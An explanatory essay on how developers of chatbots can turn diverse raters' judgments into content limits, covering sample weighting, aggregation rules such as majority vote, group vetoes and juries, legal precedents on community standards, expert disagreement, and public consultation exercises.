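*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested how much the choice of attributes matters in ordinary polls. It compared over 30,000 online interviews with Americans against 24 figures from high-quality surveys. The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting by age, sex, race, education and region reduced this error only to about 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christianity helped more, but the best method still left an error of 6 points. More elaborate methods beat raking by at most 0.3 points.

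Larger samples didn't reduce the average error either. With raking on all the attributes, it stayed at 6.3 points as the sample grew from 2,000 to 8,000 people, though the margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5. The choice of attributes could also change which side had a majority. Support for the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, was 51% after weighting by demographics and 46% after adding the political attributes.

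The attributes that matter for harm ratings may be ones that few developers record, such as how important religion is to a rater and whether the rater has been a target of toxic content, which both stood out in Kumar and colleagues' data. Good surveys measure the importance of religion in many countries, so a developer can weight by it after asking raters the same question in the same words. Population figures for how many people have been targets of toxic content are harder to find.

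### Populations nobody has counted

All the methods need reliable population figures, which are harder to get for a product used in several countries. HUMAINE covers only the US and Britain, partly because its researchers lacked suitable census data elsewhere. Censuses also leave out many attributes. Sana and colleagues took their religion targets from a survey, and set no target for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say". Mercer and colleagues combined several surveys into a model of the American population, statistically predicting answers to the questions each survey hadn't asked, but few countries have enough surveys to do this.

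For a product with users in many countries, a workable approach is to weight raters within each country by that country's own categories, then combine the countries' results in proportion to their numbers of users. This still requires figures for each country.

If the figures are uncertain, the developer can calculate the flag rate across the plausible range. In the joke example, the rate is 0.3 + 0.4 × (type B's share of the population). If that share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the rate is between 0.46 and 0.54, and reweighting can't settle whether a majority objects. If the share is between 55% and 65%, the rate is between 0.52 and 0.56, and the developer can block the joke without knowing the exact share, as long as the estimates for the two types are sound.

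## Turn the groups' ratings into one limit

Even a developer who knew exactly how everyone in the target population would rate an item would still have to choose an aggregation rule, the rule that turns many ratings into one verdict. Suppose a chatbot could tell a joke about group C, and three groups would flag it at these rates:

| Group | Share of the population | Share of the group who would flag the joke |
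|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 80% |

The population's flag rate is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35. The sample is perfect, but the verdict still depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the population | 0.35 is below 0.50 | Allow |
| Lower cut-off of 30% | 0.35 is above 0.30 | Block |
| Majority of any group | 0.80 of group C object | Block |
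| Triple weight for the targeted group | Weighted rate of 0.43 | Allow |
| Jury with equal seats for each group | Average rate of 0.48 | Allow |
| Least dissatisfaction in the worst-off group | 75% if blocked, 80% if allowed | Block |
| Personalised limits | Each person's own verdict | Allow for 65% of people |

### Majority vote and lower cut-offs

Most developers use the first rule, majority vote. *ECHO* (2025), which presents a method for anticipating AI harms, adopts a cut-off of 0.5 as common practice. Majority vote is well justified because it counts everyone once and overrules as few people as possible. Allowing the joke overrules 35% of the population, while blocking it would overrule 65%.

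But a vote doesn't measure how strongly people object, and the same small group can lose every time. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority vote silences minorities and usually reproduces a Western, white, male perspective. A representative pool would partly correct this, but group C would still have only a tenth of the votes on jokes about itself. A defender of majority vote can reply that losing a vote isn't in itself unjust, so giving a minority more power needs a further reason.

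One possible reason is that the two kinds of error aren't equally bad. If showing the joke to one person who objects is as bad as withholding it from k people who don't, the developer should block it when

flag rate > 1 / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the cut-off is 0.5. With k = 2 it is 0.33, which is low enough to block the joke, and with k = 9 it is 0.10. A developer who uses 0.5 is therefore treating the errors as equally bad, perhaps without having thought about it.

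Low cut-offs can block almost everything, as the 10% standard would have done in Parrish and colleagues' simulation. They also don't reliably protect very small groups. If group C were 1% of the population, and 80% of the group but nobody else objected to the joke, the flag rate would be only 0.8%.

### Let any group object

A developer can protect small groups by blocking whatever most members of any one group would flag. Oesterling and colleagues similarly suggest starting with whichever of their inferred rules reproduce the majority's labels, then adding those that only under-represented groups follow. Their rules can only mark items as unsafe, so adding more can't make the limit more lenient.

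The obvious danger is over-blocking. Suppose there are 30 groups, as many as DIVE has strata, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless item. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless items that the developer blocks is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Real errors would overlap, because an item that confuses one group will often confuse others. If all 30 groups made the same mistakes, the figure would be only 5%.

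Adding raters to each group would reduce false majorities. If each rater flags a harmless item 19% of the time, a group of five has about a 5% chance of producing a false majority. With 15 raters per group, the chance falls to 0.3%, and 30 groups would together block about 9% of harmless items. A group in which 80% of members really object to an item would still block it more than 99% of the time. But 30 groups of 15 means 450 ratings per item, so this only makes sense for items near the cut-off.

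Extra raters don't help when an objection is genuine but indefensible. Most members of some group might flag any picture of a gay couple, and this rule would give them a veto. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that no survey or weighted vote can justify curtailing fundamental rights. If so, somebody has to decide which objections the developer must exclude before counting.

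Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose a compromise between majority vote and a veto. People rank a set of options and mark the ones they accept. A group whose members all reject an option can block it if

size of the group / number of people who accept the option > 1 − share of options that the whole group prefers to it

Suppose 100 people judge four possible replies, including the joke, which 65 find acceptable and 35 find unacceptable. If all 35 rank it last, they agree that three-quarters of the options are better. Since 35/65 is 0.54, which is more than 0.25, they can block it. But if their rankings are so scattered that no sizeable group agrees on more than one better reply, the joke passes, even though the flag rate is still 35%.

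Dong and colleagues tried several rules on 319 sets of four chatbot replies that members of the public had ranked for an OpenAI project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). In 50 sets, majority vote approved a reply that a united minority could have blocked if groups had veto power in proportion to their size. In 52 sets, this proportional veto approved replies that fewer than half of the people accepted. The compromise did neither, as Dong and colleagues had already proved mathematically. The experiment therefore shows how often the other rules fail, but not whether people would prefer the compromise.

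The weakness of their rule is that the verdict on one reply depends on the others. A developer could get a bad reply past the rule by adding several worse ones, so that it no longer ranks last. Fixing the list of replies before anyone votes would prevent this. Dong and colleagues also prove that, under a few basic fairness conditions, only a fixed cut-off makes the verdict on each option independent of the others.

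### Give some people more say

For a joke about group C, the developer could give that group's members extra weight, because they probably understand the harm best and bear most of it. In the example, each member would have to count six times as much as a person outside the group for the weighted flag rate to reach 0.5. Group C would then have 40% of the total weight but only 10% of the population.

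Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, built a classifier that lets developers change how much each group's ratings count without retraining it. It predicts how each group of raters would judge a post about each targeted group, and the developer then sets the weights. In their tests, they gave the targeted group all the weight. The share of toxic posts that the classifier caught differed by up to 17 percentage points between groups, compared with 23 and 29 points for two older methods. They didn't compare different weights, so the smaller gap is evidence for their classifier but not for giving targeted groups more say.

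Extra weight can also make a limit more lenient, as it would for the posts about Black people in ModelCitizens. This might be right for a reclaimed slur, but it will surprise a developer who expects extra weight to mean extra protection. Some items target two groups, such as a joke about a bishop and a gay couple, so someone has to divide the extra weight between them.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose a whole panel. Its model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The developer specifies the makeup of an imaginary jury, such as six women and six men. Software then draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts their members' ratings, and takes the median of the juries' average scores. In the example, an average of 48% of jurors would flag the joke if each group had four seats, and 56% would if group C had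 six seats and the other groups had three each.

Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's own raters. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments. Two random raters disagreed about these comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. But some verdicts might have changed even with the original mix of raters, because the new model also predicted ordinary average ratings better than the standard classifier did.

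Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could fill a jury with racists, that the model may misrepresent the people it imitates, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions the company made. They want companies to publish each jury's make-up, so that outsiders can challenge it, and to remain accountable for the result. But publishing the make-up won't reveal whether the model misrepresents people, so real members of each group have to check the predicted votes.

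### Protect the worst-off group

Allowing the joke would leave 80% of group C dissatisfied, while blocking it would leave 75% of group A dissatisfied. A developer who wants to minimise dissatisfaction in the worst-off group would therefore block it, though the difference is only five percentage points. Unlike giving every group a veto, this rule also counts the people who are dissatisfied when something is blocked. If only 15% of group A had flagged the joke, blocking it would leave the other 85% dissatisfied, and the developer would allow it.

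The calculation assumes that missing out on a joke is as bad as being its target, which many people would dispute. It also doesn't account for the groups' sizes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this rule, population weighting, equal weighting and user choice as expressing different moral priorities, so more data can't show which is correct.

Developers can apply the same idea in training by giving more weight to errors on whichever group the classifier currently serves worst. But a classifier may do badly for a group because that group's raters were careless or few, and the extra weight would then make it fit noise and do worse for everyone else. A second panel from the same group would help rule this out.

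### A different limit for each person

People who disagree about a joke don't all need the same chatbot. Perfect personalisation would let the 65% who accept the joke hear it without exposing the other 35% to it.

In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted individual ratings in PluriHarms from people's demographic and psychological profiles. The average error was 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.203 for the same base model without the special training. Guessing each prompt's true average rating for everybody would apparently give an error of 0.206. The profiles help, but an average error of about 0.17 will often put a borderline item on the wrong side of someone's limit. Letting people pick a setting would be simpler, and wouldn't require a company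 to hold psychological profiles of its users.

A bigger problem with personal limits is that they protect only the user. Someone who asks for help harassing a colleague has a high tolerance for harassment, and the colleague has no say in the limit. The sensible version lets people adjust what they themselves see, within an outer limit that applies to everyone. The developer still needs another rule to set that outer limit.

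### Should tolerance set the limit at all?

All of these rules treat people's tolerance as the thing to measure. US courts have long done this in obscenity cases. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), jurors apply "contemporary community standards" to decide whether a work appeals to prurient interest and is patently offensive. But a work is obscene only if it also lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, and under *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) local opinion doesn't settle that question. In 1974, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Georgia cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film that a local jury had found obscene. The law therefore gives weight to a community's tolerance, but within limits the community doesn't control.

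The internet made it harder to decide which community's standards should apply. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court observed that applying community standards online would mean judging material by the standards of the community most likely to take offence. Similarly, if a developer set one worldwide limit and let any country's objection block content, the most easily offended country would determine the limit.

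Canadian courts used to ask what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing. Both of DIVE's questions concern how harmful an image is, not whether other people may look at it. In *R v Labaye* (2005), a case about group sex at a private Montreal club, the Supreme Court of Canada dropped the tolerance test for indecency by seven votes to two. The majority considered it too subjective and wanted more room for minority practices. Prosecutors now have to prove that conduct causes or seriously risks harm to a value protected by the constitution or similar laws, such as other people's liberty. They also have to prove that the harm is incompatible with the proper functioning of society. The two dissenting judges wanted to keep community standards.

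A harm test clearly suits advice about drug doses, because whether the advice injures people doesn't depend on how raters feel about it. Harm and feelings are harder to separate for insults, since much of the harm is people's reactions. Ratings from the people an insult targets are therefore evidence of harm as well as votes. Someone must still decide how much harm is too much, and a harm test moves that decision from the public to judges or, for a chatbot, to the developer's staff.

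The British Board of Film Classification combines the two approaches. It consults the public every four or five years, and asked about 12,000 people before it issued its 2024 guidelines. These became stricter about some violence and about sex scenes on the border between the 12 and 15 ratings, and more relaxed about brief cannabis use. But public tolerance mostly affects which age rating a film gets. The board holds that adults should be free to watch what they like unless it is illegal or potentially harmful, so a scene that most people dislike may get an 18 certificate but not a ban. AI developers could likewise let surveys guide default settings and limits for teenagers, but require evidence of harm or a legal reason before refusing something to every adult.

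### Experts disagree too

If harm should set the limit, having experts judge it instead of the public doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. Their agreement on eight qualities, including the severity of potential harm, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

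The experts agreed least about whether a chatbot had made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist scored 92% of the replies 2 out of 5, explaining that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI deserved a high score. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores is a policy choice, and that it produces a standard none of the experts holds.

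With only three raters, the study can't show how divided psychiatrists are in general. The low agreement may partly reflect how similar the replies were in quality, because scores typically deviated by only about half a point. According to the abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but in the paper's figures it was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) than for suicidal ideation (0.598). More seriously, the paper first describes 5 as the best score on every quality, then treats 5 as the most harmful, so it is unclear whether the psychiatrist who was strictest about reminders saw the most harm in the replies or the least.

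A developer can write a rule about reminders even if psychiatrists disagree about them, and anyone can check whether a reply follows the rule. Experts are more useful for establishing the facts behind it, such as whether reminders make people in a crisis close the chat. The developer also has to decide how many of those people to risk driving away in order to stop others from mistaking a chatbot for a therapist. That is a question of values, and patients have as much claim to answer it as psychiatrists do.

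Jafari and colleagues suggest that strong disagreement should trigger human review or more cautious behaviour. Human review is the safer option because, as they point out, a cautious chatbot that refuses to engage may make a distressed person feel worse.

### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The platform they used, Polis, sorts people into groups by their voting patterns and multiplies the groups' approval rates, which favours proposals that every group supports. Multiplying the rates for the three groups in the example would give the joke a score of 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.09. A joke that 65% of each group accepted would score 0.27, although the population's overall approval would be the same.

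Anthropic trained one research model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. The two sets of rules overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in a standard test and was about as capable as the other. Anthropic edited the proposals and decided what to do with the results. It later added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

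OpenAI had already run pilots with around 1,000 people, which informed some of the changes announced in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Later that year, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the US (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). All respondents had to be able to read English.

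These participants ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and an AI model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the AI model about 80% of the time. They never reviewed the Spec itself, so this doesn't mean they approved of 80% of its rules. Rankings, like HUMAINE's comparisons, also don't show where people would set a threshold.

OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. Participants also favoured allowing erotica and tailored political messages, but OpenAI adopted neither change, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). A reasonable argument for overruling them on political messages was that people who judge one reply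 at a time can't see the danger of mass manipulation. But OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted that argument.

The CoVal project used the same participants' own criteria for a good reply. Hitzig and colleagues published about 15,000 of these criteria and a shorter version that keeps up to four popular, compatible ones for each prompt. They concede that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views. For example, on a question about polygyny in Senegal, some people wanted no religious commentary and others wanted Islamic context, but the shorter version includes neither. When 982 people compared new replies, they preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, against 50% expected by chance.

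In all of these exercises, the company kept the final say. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that participation matters less than which arguments influenced the decision. By that standard, a developer should publish the proposals it rejected and why it rejected them, as well as the number of people it consulted.

### What to publish with a limit

Whatever rule a developer chooses, some people will be subject to a limit they disagree with, and they need enough information to challenge it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting what is off limits, who decided this, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. Jafari and colleagues want developers to report how well raters agreed and which experts' perspectives shaped the system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also recommends reporting the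 reasons for disagreement, and warns against averaging ratings for items without a consensus.

Suppose a developer recruits 30 raters from each group in the example, and blocks anything that most of the population or most of the targeted group would flag. The published record for the joke could look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who used the service last month, by group |
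| Sample | 30 volunteers each from groups A, B and C, from a paid online panel; nobody without internet access |
| Weights | 1.8 for each A rater, 0.9 for each B rater and 0.3 for each C rater |
| Rule | Block if over 50% of the population or of the targeted group object; the safety team chose this before seeing any ratings |
| Uncertainty | Population: 35% object (95% interval 24% to 46%); group C: 80% (66% to 94%) |
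| Dissenting groups | 75% of group A and 60% of group B would allow the joke; most of those who gave a reason thought it harmless |
| Review date | In 12 months, or sooner if the service opens in a new country |

The intervals account only for chance variation, not for the possibility that the volunteers are atypical. The dissenters here are most of the population, so a developer who listed only minorities as dissenters would hide the people this rule overrules. Choosing the rule before seeing the ratings also matters, because a developer who already knew the flag rates could find a defensible rule for either verdict. The limit needs a review date because tolerance and the service's users both change. If complaints from one group rise sharply, the developer should review it sooner.
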